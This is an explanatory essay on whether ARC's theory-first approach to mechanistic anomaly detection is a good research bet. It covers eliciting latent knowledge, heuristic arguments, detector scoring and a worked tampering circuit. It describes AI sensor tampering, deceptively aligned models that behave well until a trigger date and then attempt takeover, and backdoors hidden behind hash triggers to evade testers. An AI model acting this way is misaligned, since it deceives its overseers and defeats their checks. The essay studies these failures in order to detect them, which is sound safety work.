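# Is theory-first anomaly detection for AI systems a good research bet?

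## What is the theory-first agenda, and what is the alternative?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed safety technique for AI systems. It flags an output whose internal cause differs from the one that explains the same behaviour on trusted data. It is meant for cases where the output itself looks good. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, founded by Paul Christiano in 2021. ARC wants to define mathematically what explains a network's behaviour, then build a detector on that definition. Most AI safety groups work closer to existing models, and a visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), reports that ARC has a reputation among them for being unusually theoretical and abstract.

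Readers who know the name from tests of what AI models can do are probably thinking of ARC Evals, then a separate team within the same organisation. The team announced its departure in September 2023 and became METR that December. Its work on measuring autonomous AI agents is not part of this agenda.

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function and passes the result on. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the same. In training, a program runs the network on many examples, computes a loss (a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones) and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. The trained network works, but nobody wrote down the procedure it follows. Anyone with the file can read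 every weight and activation, but nothing in the file explains what they mean. As *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts, researchers first hoped to match single units to single concepts, such as a "cat" unit, but soon gave that up.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and outputs the footage it expects the cameras to record next. People rate examples of predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search program picks the actions whose predicted footage the model rates highest.

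The search covers plans too complicated for anyone to follow, and it ranks them by footage alone. A plan that stops the robber yields footage of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does a plan that feeds the cameras a false picture or puts a fake in the diamond's place. The last two plans are examples of sensor tampering, which means making the measurements look good without making the situation good.

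A small version of this problem has already happened. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm ended up between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera at another angle would have fixed that. Christiano and colleagues think adding sensors is sensible but don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any given set. Their other reason is that they think something is badly wrong if people have to keep buying more cameras to guard against their own AI.

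The example also gives some reason for hope, because if the predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, its activations must contain information about the doctoring. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such information honestly when the footage hides it.

The first thing anyone would try is to attach a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest on the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample. Two quite different reporters could come out of this training:

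- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, for instance, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers accordingly.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers on the simple cases, so they have the same loss and training does not favour the translator. If the human labels contain mistakes, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them. If a tampering plan is good enough to fool people, the simulator's answer is that the diamond is safe.

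### From the right answer to the usual cause

By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved almost entirely to a different approach, described in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Training a reporter means getting the network to compute one particular property, "the diamond is really there", when nobody knows how the network represents diamonds and nobody can label the hard cases. The new approach is less demanding. It starts with a set of trusted cases, the reference data, in which the footage shows a diamond and the diamond is really there. The aim is then to find what in the network's weights causes it to predict such footage in those cases, and whether the same thing causes the prediction in a new case.

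Suppose the network works like a physics simulation. On the reference data, successive frames match because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the frames still match, but only because someone observed the diamond and built an object to look like it. The original arrangement of atoms was not stable, so the usual explanation fails. ARC argues that it would fail even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom. The arrangement normally persists because small disturbances are too weak to change it, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave it unchanged. ARC suggests that if a robber could somehow keep the diamond appearing for the normal reason, we might as well define that as not stealing it.

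This approach is attractive because nobody has to describe theft or tampering in advance. It depends instead on clean reference data and on the word "reason", which doesn't have an exact meaning yet.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, the ARC researcher Mark Xu compared ordinary anomaly detection to a factory that measures its widgets and throws out any that lie several standard deviations from the average. With an advanced AI, there may be no outward measurement that separates good cases from bad ones, so ARC's detector has to look at how the system arrived at its output. Let *f* be the model combined with some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts a safe-looking diamond. Let *D* be the reference data, E[*f*] the average of *f* over *D*, and *x*\* a new input. ARC wants to know how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the same factors that make *f* vary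 within *D*, and how much comes from something new. A network may process a strange input in the usual way, as in Xu's example of one that adds two numbers larger than any it met in training by the same method as always, and it may process an ordinary-looking input in a way it never used on *D*.

ARC hopes the same test would catch deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training because that serves other goals it will pursue later. Filan raised the case of an AI that behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over, and Xu worked through a version of it. Suppose the network first checks whether the day is earlier than 50, and training never goes past day 40. The network behaves flawlessly in training, but any full explanation of that behaviour has to include the fact that the check always returned "yes". On day 50 it returns "no", so the explanation no longer holds, and the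 detector raises an alarm before anyone knows what the network does after a "no". The operators could then take the system offline and retrain it on that case. ARC concedes that this may not be enough where even a brief shutdown would be disastrous, or where people cannot judge the flagged case.

### ARC's plan in three steps

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work as follows:

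1. Formalise explanation, so that "this is why the network does that" becomes a mathematical statement.
2. Find explanations for the behaviours that matter, specific enough to separate a real diamond (or a real smiling face) from a faked picture of one.
3. Check whether a particular new output falls under the explanation.

ARC illustrates the steps with an example it admits is a caricature. Suppose a single unit is on when the network represents a person standing in front of the camera. When the unit is on, the network predicts a face on screen, and on the reference data the unit is on when one would expect a person to be there. This explains why the network predicts faces. Now suppose somebody is going to show the camera a photograph of a face. The network predicts a face while the unit is off, so the prediction does not have its usual cause. ARC does not expect to find such a convenient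 unit, only something far messier that plays the same role.

The explanation need not be readable by people. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, ARC was willing to consider an explanation containing as many numbers as the model. This differs from most mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into terms a person can follow. However, ARC says its plan cannot succeed without progress on some of the same core problems.

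The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on the first step through "heuristic arguments", which are weaker than proofs and open to revision. It named the second step as the natural candidate for the main technical risk because it had no simple, intuitive account of why such explanations should be findable. In late 2022, ARC divided its research roughly equally among the three steps. That balance has since shifted. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and mostly a low priority.

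### Building detectors first

The empirical-first approach also starts with a model and some reference data, but skips the definition. One of the simplest methods is to run the model on the trusted inputs, record the activations, fit a many-dimensional bell curve to them, and flag any new input whose activations would be very improbable under that curve. If labelled examples of the bad behaviour exist, developers can instead train a probe, a small classifier that looks for a chosen property in the activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* takes an approach closer in spirit to ARC's. It uses influence functions (a standard tool for estimating how strongly one example bears on a model's behaviour on another) to measure how well a small trusted set accounts for the model's output, and flags outputs that the set fails to account for. All three methods run on existing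 networks.

Without a definition of "unusual cause", researchers need test cases in which they know the cause because they put it there. The most common is the backdoor, where developers train a model to behave normally except when the input contains a trigger. The detector has to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive, which is probably much easier than inspecting an idle model to work out whether it has a backdoor. There are also more natural tests. For example, when a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, the detector has to distinguish whether the error occurs because the model lacks the answer or because the character would lack it.

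The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself proposed both kinds of test. It said it was very excited about empirical work, including work that produces something useful on large networks without any promise of holding up indefinitely. Both camps therefore support experiments, but they disagree about whether theory or experiments should lead, because of ARC's standard of success. ARC rejects an algorithm if it can see any plausible story about how the algorithm eventually breaks down. This lets it discard most ideas quickly on paper, though it acknowledges that it may miss methods that work by exploiting some structure in real networks. Empirical researchers run the opposite risk of accepting a method that later fails. A detector may catch every planted backdoor and still miss a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to, because the planted cases were a poor stand-in.

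### How to score a detector

Researchers can evaluate detectors the same way however they arrive at them. A detector scores each case by how suspicious it is and raises an alarm when the score is above a set threshold. It can make two kinds of error: flagging a normal case (a false alarm) or letting an anomalous one through (a miss). A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

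AUROC can mislead because detectors with the same score can make very different errors. A detector that ranks 95% of anomalies above every normal case and the other 5% below every normal case has an AUROC of 0.95. It can catch the first group without any false alarms, but it misses the rest unless the threshold is low enough to flag every normal case too. A second detector that ranks every anomaly above 95% of normal cases and below the other 5% also has an AUROC of 0.95, but it catches nothing until it raises false alarms on 5% of normal cases. This difference might not matter much for ordinary quality control, but it matters more than the score if a single miss could be catastrophic or if people have to examine every alarm.

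Detection is even harder when anomalies are rare. Suppose 10 cases in a million are anomalous, and a detector catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of normal cases. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,100 will be real.

### What it takes to judge a research bet

Whether ARC's order of work is a good one depends on both its chance of success and how valuable success would be. All three steps must work, so if each had an even chance given the ones before it, the whole plan would have one chance in eight. A plan with a low chance of success can still be worth pursuing if the benefit is large enough, and here the benefit would be a detector that keeps working on systems far more capable than the people overseeing them.

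The Alignment Research Center expects most of its impact to come from partial successes rather than decisive solutions. If the second step proved impossible in general, it would still hope to have methods that find explanations in many practical cases, and a precise goal against which interpretability researchers could measure their work. The value of these results is debatable, partly because a sceptic can argue that the plan put the whole difficulty of alignment into the step that failed.

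However, theory-first work takes time, and what it uses is mostly the working years of a small number of people with rare skills. A detector that arrives after the systems it was meant to check has lost much of its value, even if the mathematics is sound. Whether the work is a good bet depends on the best other thing the same people could be doing, which differs from person to person. A mathematician who leaves ARC won't necessarily be good at building probes, so what they would do instead of a year of theory may be worth less than a year of work by somebody already skilled at experiments.

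## Why define explanation before building detectors?

ARC started with the definition of explanation because its researchers think interpretability has no reliable way to tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds right. It could instead have built detectors first and looked for a theory once it saw where they failed.

### Telling a correct explanation from a plausible one

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the individual units of language models are much easier to understand than the field had believed. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). Some OpenAI employees called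 this a landmark in the history of science. Interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic, according to *I Can See Everything* (2026), a survey of the reactions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that understanding some of what a unit does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. For example, a unit that responds to pointed objects could also be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a unit for socks. Counting the units with one main meaning doesn't resolve this objection, because the count doesn't measure how much of the network's behaviour those meanings account for.

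*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a similar problem in earlier work, where different teams mapped combinations of units in the same model and got different maps.

In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano proposes defining what counts as an explanation before looking for one. Given a formal definition and a program that can easily score candidates against it, a computer can search for explanations without anyone having to judge whether a story about a unit is convincing. It adjusts a candidate, keeps the changes that raise its score and repeats, which is roughly how training finds a model's weights.

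For its first few years, the agenda had no clear way to score explanations. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) says that ARC had been producing estimates with no particular benchmark for deciding when they were good enough. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, recalled that ARC had tried criteria based on bits of surprise, but that it was always confusing why an explanation needed to meet them. ARC now defines an explanation as whatever extra information lets an algorithm estimate a quantity, such as how often a network misbehaves, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same computing time.

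Under ARC's first version of this score, an explanation could score well by simply containing the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring good estimates across many randomly chosen questions. It also requires the estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning deduced from the network's structure and not inferred from sampled behaviour. Hilton concedes that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". He says its researchers can classify most cases with confidence, but outsiders have no definition to check those classifications against.

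A public contest in 2026 showed why the missing definition matters. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited people to improve on its algorithms for estimating the average outputs of simple layered networks with random weights. One entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), brought the error score below a quarter of the random-sampling reference in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*. The entry sped up the arithmetic and ran every network on the same carefully spaced inputs, chosen without regard to the network. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC also offers separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, at its own discretion, for the methods that most improve understanding, and says it is less interested in heavy sampling, tuned constants and opaque code. Random networks contain little structure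 to explain, so shortcuts like skye_nygaard's may do worse on trained ones. Still, the search for mechanistic methods is only as well defined as the word "mechanistic", and for now people at ARC have to judge which methods qualify.

Researchers can also have a test without a theory. ARC itself has recommended that interpretability researchers measure their progress on practical tasks, such as recognising when a planted backdoor is responsible for an output. Empirical researchers can do that today, but they can't score an explanation of a behaviour whose cause nobody planted or knows, which is the case ARC cares about.

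### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center wants to understand a network completely, but only an algorithm has to be able to use that understanding. Christiano thinks this makes the goal less ambitious in one important way, since finding any explanation is easier than finding one that people can comprehend. He expects that most kinds of interpretability, if they worked, would produce the explanations he needs. But he acknowledges that the goal may be harder in another way, because an explanation that satisfies a person may not be a valid formal argument.

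Once nobody has to read the explanation, it can grow with the model. Christiano's simplest hope is that an explanation never needs more numbers than the network it explains. He then considers how long the search would take under different methods of finding the network:

- If developers found the network by trying weights at random, trying explanations at random would take no longer, because there would be no more possibilities to go through.
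- If they found it by making small random changes and keeping the improvements, each change to the network would need a matching change to the explanation. The search keeps pace as long as the second change is no larger than the first.
- Real training uses gradient descent, which calculates the direction of improvement for all the weights at once. That is harder to analyse, but Christiano thinks an argument that covers small random changes would plausibly extend to it.

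Christiano also gives a case in which the simplest hope fails. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule, which takes perhaps 200 bits to write down. If a live cell in one place tends to be followed by a live cell somewhere else, the cause may be a "glider", a small pattern that travels across the grid. Other correlations might depend on a pattern of 250 cells, which takes more information to describe than the rule itself. But a pattern can only cause a noticeable correlation if it arises often enough when the grid starts from random cells, so a search that uses as much computing time as the simulation should find it. Christiano therefore replaces the limit on size with a limit on effort, so that finding the explanation should take no more computation than finding and running the model. He calls this plausible and says he hasn't found a clear counterexample,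 but he hasn't proved it.

If the limit holds, explaining a network might take about as much compute as training it. ARC regards doubling the compute as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, but a developer in a close race might not.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, supports the idea with the history of mathematics. Mathematicians found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so perhaps a computer that finds phenomena by gradient descent can also explain them by gradient descent. He considers this much riskier than the claim that explanations exist at all, and less likely than not to be true. The analogy is also loose, because mathematicians tend to work on questions they see some hope of understanding, whereas training selects only for low loss.

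Giving up on human-readable explanations also has a drawback. A person who can follow an explanation may notice that it misses the point even when it scores well. With a formal object containing billions of numbers, we have to rely entirely on the definition of explanation, so a small mistake in that definition could go unnoticed.

### Which activations matter?

Neyman sees at least two faults in the simple detector that fits a bell curve to trusted activations.

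A plain outlier detector treats every direction in the space of activations alike, even though some directions affect the network's output far more than others. Rescaling each direction by how much it normally varies doesn't fix this, because a direction can vary a lot and still have little effect on the output. The detector might therefore flag an unusual but harmless change in the lighting and miss a modest change in the few activations that control the output.

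The other fault is that the detector can miss an anomaly in a non-linear combination of activations. Suppose three activations are each always +1 or −1, and their product is always +1 on the reference data. That leaves four possible patterns, in which either all three activations are positive or exactly one is. If the four are equally common, each activation averages zero and no two are correlated, so the fitted bell curve is centred on zero with the same spread in every direction. If a new input then produces −1, −1 and −1, the product becomes −1, and that change may be all the rest of the network responds to. But the new point is exactly as far from the centre as every trusted point, so the detector classifies it as normal.

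Neyman wants to start with a formal explanation of why the model gets high reward on the reference data. That explanation would involve particular features, a simple example being the product of three activations. The detector would then use only those features to predict the model's reward on a new input, and flag the input if they don't account for the reward.

This is a good argument against the bell curve, but a weak one against building detectors first. Without any theory of explanation, a researcher can weight each direction by how strongly it affects the output, or fit a more flexible shape than a bell curve. Choosing among the non-linear features remains hard. A layer with 10,000 activations has about 167 billion products of three, and on any new input some of them will look strange by chance. An explanation would narrow the choice to the features responsible for the network's behavior.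 Existing detectors do need improvement. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) found none that was effective across all their models and tasks. But nobody can yet compare existing detectors with Neyman's version, because nobody has a suitable explanation of a realistic network.

### Failures that present models can't show

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tends to reject any algorithm that it can imagine failing, partly because evidence is lacking. ARC thinks existing models pose hard problems of anomaly detection but no hard cases of eliciting latent knowledge. It proposed miniature versions, including a grid in which a robot can either trap a robber or push diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras. It expects these to be fairly easy, and ordinary training on labelled examples should work, because there is little reason why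 imitating human judgement would be simpler for a network than reporting what happened. A method could pass every such test and still fail on a system that models its overseers well.

Hilton illustrates what behavioural tests would miss with a model much like Xu's day-50 network, which behaves normally unless the year is 2032. To catch it, testers have to convince the model that 2032 has arrived, and a capable model will notice inconsistencies in forged newspaper articles. Testers have almost no chance if the model instead misbehaves only on inputs whose cryptographic hash starts with 100 zeros. A hash function turns an input into a string of bits and is quick to compute but very hard to reverse, so testers would have to find such an input by trial, which takes around 10³⁰ attempts. Somebody who could read the weights might still find and remove the branch that causes the misbehaviour.

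The same way of thinking also exposed a problem with the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own plan. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, ordinary mechanistic analysis of the finished network would fail in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of the network's structure as it appears during training. Experiments on ordinary networks are unlikely to have led anyone to that conclusion.

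The conclusion's usefulness depends on how closely real networks resemble the worst case. Training has no obvious tendency to scramble its results the way a cryptographer would, so practical detectors may not need to meet ARC's requirement. The requirement is also demanding. David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, pointed out that a developer might keep adapting an old base model instead of training a new one. ARC would then have missed the training it needed to watch, and might have to ask the developer to start from scratch.

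In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano also worries that current safety methods could all stop working at around the same point, because methods of the same type rest on similar assumptions. Monitoring, for example, may break down once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when an untrusted AI points it out. He wouldn't count on these failures to show researchers how to replace the methods. He thinks a model that tries to take over a government would be showing the same behaviour as one that hacks a company to get a reward, just in a smarter system, so he expects no conceptual surprise between the two. If so, researchers can do much of the thinking now, before the emergency takes up everyone's attention.

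That supports having some people, but not most, work on theory today. Christiano himself now thinks the large majority of alignment work should go toward building scientific understanding, with a little effort reserved for the most promising new methods.

### What would be left if the search failed?

Christiano expects several benefits even if nobody can find explanations for arbitrary networks, as long as explanations exist and the rest of the plan works. ARC would still have its practical search algorithms. Interpretability researchers could use ARC's precise goal to check whether they understand a particular model well enough, even if they couldn't explain some other model. They would also know of concrete cases where explanation looks intractable, and could concentrate on those. The rest of the plan would be ready for anyone who later found a way to produce explanations.

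Christiano calls "if the rest of the plan works" a big if. By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged that nobody had managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. For now, then, if the research fails, it is unlikely to leave behind a detector that lacks only the explanations. A precise goal and better search algorithms are more realistic benefits, since they depend mainly on the definition. Christiano also thought that if a decisive solution to alignment were clearly impossible, ARC should make a major push towards empirical work.

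Christiano himself raised the worry that the plan only moves the difficulty of alignment into finding explanations. His main reply is that the difficulty would at least be of a different kind. Much of the trouble with alignment is that nobody can define what they want, whereas a search for explanations would have a definite objective, even if it turns out to be intractable.

The reply is reasonable but limited. Factoring a large number is well posed, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying, but that doesn't tell you how to find the factors. Some of the conceptual difficulty also remains until "mechanistic" and "usual cause" are defined.

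Christiano's further defence is that a failure here might be a problem for every attempt to extract a network's knowledge of tampering. Suppose developers had perfect labels showing which actions protect the diamond and which tamper with the sensors, but still could not efficiently train a classifier to separate the two. The network would then have no knowledge of the tampering that anyone could hope to extract.

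One of Christiano's test cases comes from number theory. A quick check for whether a number *n* is prime is to raise 2 to the power *n* − 1 and divide by *n*. For any prime above 2, the remainder is 1. But 561 also gives a remainder of 1, although it is 3 × 11 × 17, so the same output can have two causes. We can tell them apart by looking at the intermediate steps. On the way to 2⁵⁶⁰, the calculation passes through 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves a remainder of 67, and squaring 67 gives a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only 1 and −1 would have squares that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have turned this observation into a reliable test. Christiano asks whether a computer could get from the unreliable test to a reliable one mechanically, without a mathematician's insight.

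He suspects that an argument showing the classifier can always be found would probably show the same for explanations. But he has no proof of either claim, and one could be true without the other. If classifiers are easy to find and explanations are not, a simple probe might succeed on exactly the cases where ARC's plan fails, provided someone can supply the labels.

### A smaller goal, and how much of it survived

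After leaving the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Matolcsi wrote a sequence of posts about the obstacles in its agenda, which ARC publicised on its own blog. He had become very sceptical of the full plan, though he thought a useful technique might emerge along the way. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, replied in 2025 with a defence that did not depend on the full plan succeeding or on such a technique emerging. Speaking for himself, he said the best case for ARC was the intermediate goal of developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments well enough to apply it convincingly to neural networks. He expected such a framework to be useful for the same reason that completely reverse-engineering networks would be. Anomaly detection would serve as a proof of concept, which ARC could revise or replace.

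This position is easier to defend. For example, false alarms in anomaly detection were among the objections that worried Hilton most, but they matter much less if anomaly detection is only one possible use. He basically agreed that explaining everything in a network is incredibly daunting, though he still thought the target was promising. He wanted ARC to identify concrete points of disagreement and test them.

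Matolcsi agreed that a framework like that would be exciting in itself, but he thought his main objection still applied. Networks trained on real data contain empirical regularities, facts with no further explanation inside the model, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". A method for explaining arbitrary networks has to distinguish the facts to accept as given from the facts to explain. He strongly suspected that even a general method for many small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks would have a similar problem. Explaining such networks one at a time might avoid it, but that didn't excite him much. He asked Hilton for a goal that avoided the problem and would still be widely useful.

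Hilton talked to others and decided that Matolcsi was basically right. Any realistic model that poses an alignment problem will have learned from empirical data. Hilton and his colleagues came up with one possible exception, estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, but they didn't find it compelling. The model would still have learned from real data, the regularities in that data might still matter to the estimate, and the restriction to formal cases would make the result less valuable.

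He still favored putting the definition first. He thought empirical regularities were no harder a problem than formal explanation, and he expected them to become much more concrete once the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a notion of explanation to work with. But he now thought it was worth working on both in parallel to some extent. In its 2026 account of its research, ARC reported that it had still spent very little time thinking concretely about real-world data, but that within a few months the subject had gone from a problem it didn't know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions it hadn't got around to.

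## What would a formal explanation of a network be?

A formal explanation, in ARC's sense, is something a program takes as input, along with the network's weights, to estimate a number such as the network's average loss. The more of the relevant structure the explanation describes, the more accurate the estimate should be. ARC gave up on using mathematical proofs, the obvious candidate for such explanations, and its reasons for doing so shaped what it looked for instead.

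### Why not a proof?

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to pick out the largest of several numbers. They then wrote a series of proofs, each showing that the network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a lower limit on accuracy that holds even in the worst case.

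Running the network on every possible input proves such a limit and gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is enormous. A one-line proof can show that the accuracy is at least 0%, but that is useless. Gross and colleagues found proofs between these extremes by using what they understood about the network to skip parts of the checking. More understanding led to shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. Researchers can therefore use proofs to grade explanations, which is what ARC wanted.

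As the proofs became shorter, however, the limits became looser. Gross and colleagues attribute this to "compounding structureless errors". Whenever a proof skips a small interaction between parts of the network, it has to allow for the largest effect that interaction could have. Suppose a proof skips 1,000 interactions, each of which moves some score up or down by one point, with no pattern to the directions. Together they will typically move the score by about 32 points. But unless someone proves that there is no pattern, the proof has to allow for all 1,000 moving the score in the same direction. The proof then carries this overestimate into the next layer, where it adds another.

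This was a one-layer network doing a toy task, and even there one part of the proof was hard to shorten. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work but concluded that guarantees of this kind are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that this is because a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because nothing seems to favour one digit over another, but no one has proved it.

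ARC prefers to assume a lack of structure by default and correct the estimate whenever somebody points out structure. It wrote an explanation of this kind for the same small transformer, approximating the skipped interactions instead of bounding them as the proofs had. The resulting estimate was much closer to the true accuracy, but it comes with no guarantee.

### A default guess that can be revised

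This default is called the presumption of independence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines it as guessing that the average of a product *XY* is the average of *X* times the average of *Y* when you know nothing about how *X* and *Y* are related. For two events, you multiply their probabilities.

They illustrate it with prime numbers. Near 10,000, roughly one number in 9.2 is prime. If the primality of *x* and *x* + 2 were independent, both would be prime in about one case in 85. Known connections between them raise that estimate by about 30%, mainly because *x* + 2 is odd whenever *x* is an odd prime, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. Assuming independence for *x* and *x* + 1 also gives one in 85, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the true answer is zero. A heuristic argument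 can therefore make people confident in a completely wrong estimate until somebody notices the connection it missed.

ARC wants a program that can do this kind of reasoning for any quantity. Such a program is a heuristic estimator, written G(*Y* | π). It takes a precisely defined quantity *Y* and an explanation π, and returns a best guess at *Y* in light of π. Like a proof checker, G uses only the arguments it is given. But a proof checker gives no verdict on a claim until it has a complete proof, whereas G always returns a number.

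*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the simple example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. With no information, each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. If the estimator receives a proof that the digit for 101 is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5. A proof that the digit for 102 is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are proved, the estimate equals the correct sum, 78.

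The proof about 101 was correct, but it moved the estimate further from the truth. This will sometimes happen by chance with any estimator that takes in information piece by piece, and someone could also cause it deliberately by presenting only the digits above 4.5. A valid proof of a conclusion doesn't have this weakness. The weakness matters because ARC wants a computer to search for explanations, and the search may find one-sided arguments as easily as representative ones.

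Nobody has written down a fully general G. The 2022 paper lists six properties that it should have. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and if π contains a proof that *Y* can't be negative, the estimate shouldn't be negative either. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six. The 2024 paper added that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since if it can predict that an estimate is probably too low, it should already have given a higher one. This requirement is hard to make precise. An estimator can satisfy one version by treating the test questions as a special case. Another version is #P-hard for the simplest kind of estimator, which is generally taken to mean intractable, even when applied to a fairly simple problem about products of random numbers.

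### Three bits and a tampering switch

A small circuit, almost the same as one the Alignment Research Center uses, illustrates the basic idea. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. Let *a* = *x* AND *y*, let *b* = *x* AND *z*, and let the output be *a* AND *b*.

Both *a* and *b* are on a quarter of the time. If the estimator has no explanation, it treats them as independent and estimates that the output is on 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. But *a* and *b* both depend on *x*. The output is on exactly when all three flips come up 1, which happens 1/8 of the time.

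An explanation can close this gap by specifying a covariance for the estimator to track. The covariance of two quantities measures how much they move together, and it equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

1. The covariance of *x* with itself (its variance) is 1/4, as for any fair coin flip.
2. Since *a* is *x* multiplied by *y*, and *y* averages 1/2, the covariance of *a* with *x* is half of that, or 1/8.
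3. Since *b* is *x* multiplied by *z*, the covariance of *a* with *b* is half as much again, or 1/16.
4. The average of *a* AND *b* is therefore 1/16 from the default guess plus 1/16 from the covariance, which makes 1/8.

The calculation follows the wiring of the circuit without trying any of the eight possible inputs. This saves no work with three bits. But if the same two gates were part of a circuit with 300 input bits, there would be more than 10⁹⁰ inputs to try, and the calculation would be just as short.

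If we add a tampering switch *t*, the output becomes (*a* AND *b*) OR *t*. The output being on represents the cameras showing a safe diamond. In the reference data *t* is always off, so the output is still on 1/8 of the time. The same explanation accounts for this, with *a* and *b* connected through *x* and *t* playing no part. When a new input arrives, the detector uses this explanation to estimate the output and compares the estimate with the circuit's actual output.

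| *x*, *y*, *z* | *t* | Estimate from the explanation | Actual output | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

When *x* is 0 and *t* is 1, the output looks just as good as it does in normal operation, but the explanation doesn't account for it, so the detector raises an alarm even though it was given no examples of tampering. If *x*, *y*, *z* and *t* are all 1, somebody has thrown the switch, but the output would have been on anyway, so this detector doesn't raise an alarm. A stricter detector could also check whether *t* is still off, as it was throughout the reference data, and would flag both cases. Which rule is better depends on what we mean by "the same cause".

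In 2024, Christiano and colleagues sketched a method for real networks that uses the network's loss. Let *D* be the reference data and *x*\* a new input on which the network also has a low loss.

1. Search for a set of explanations Π that makes G(average loss on *D* | Π) low. Without any explanation, the estimator has no reason to expect the network to do better than chance, so a low estimate means that Π accounts for the good performance.
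2. Calculate G(loss on *x*\* | Π), using the same Π. If this is low too, the usual reasons cover the new case. If it is high, the network did well for some reason that Π doesn't contain, and the detector flags *x*\*.

Anyone can find the loss on *x*\* by running the network, so an estimate of it is useful only because it leaves out whatever Π leaves out. If Π were a complete copy of the four-bit circuit, including the switch, the estimate would match the output in every row of the table and the detector would never go off. If Π left out something that ordinary cases depend on, the detector would go off on ordinary cases. So Π has to contain what the reference behaviour needs and not much else.

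In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, another plausible definition of explanation alongside heuristic arguments. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping out the activations that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right, and checking whether the network's behaviour stays the same. ARC expected both approaches to face similar difficulties.

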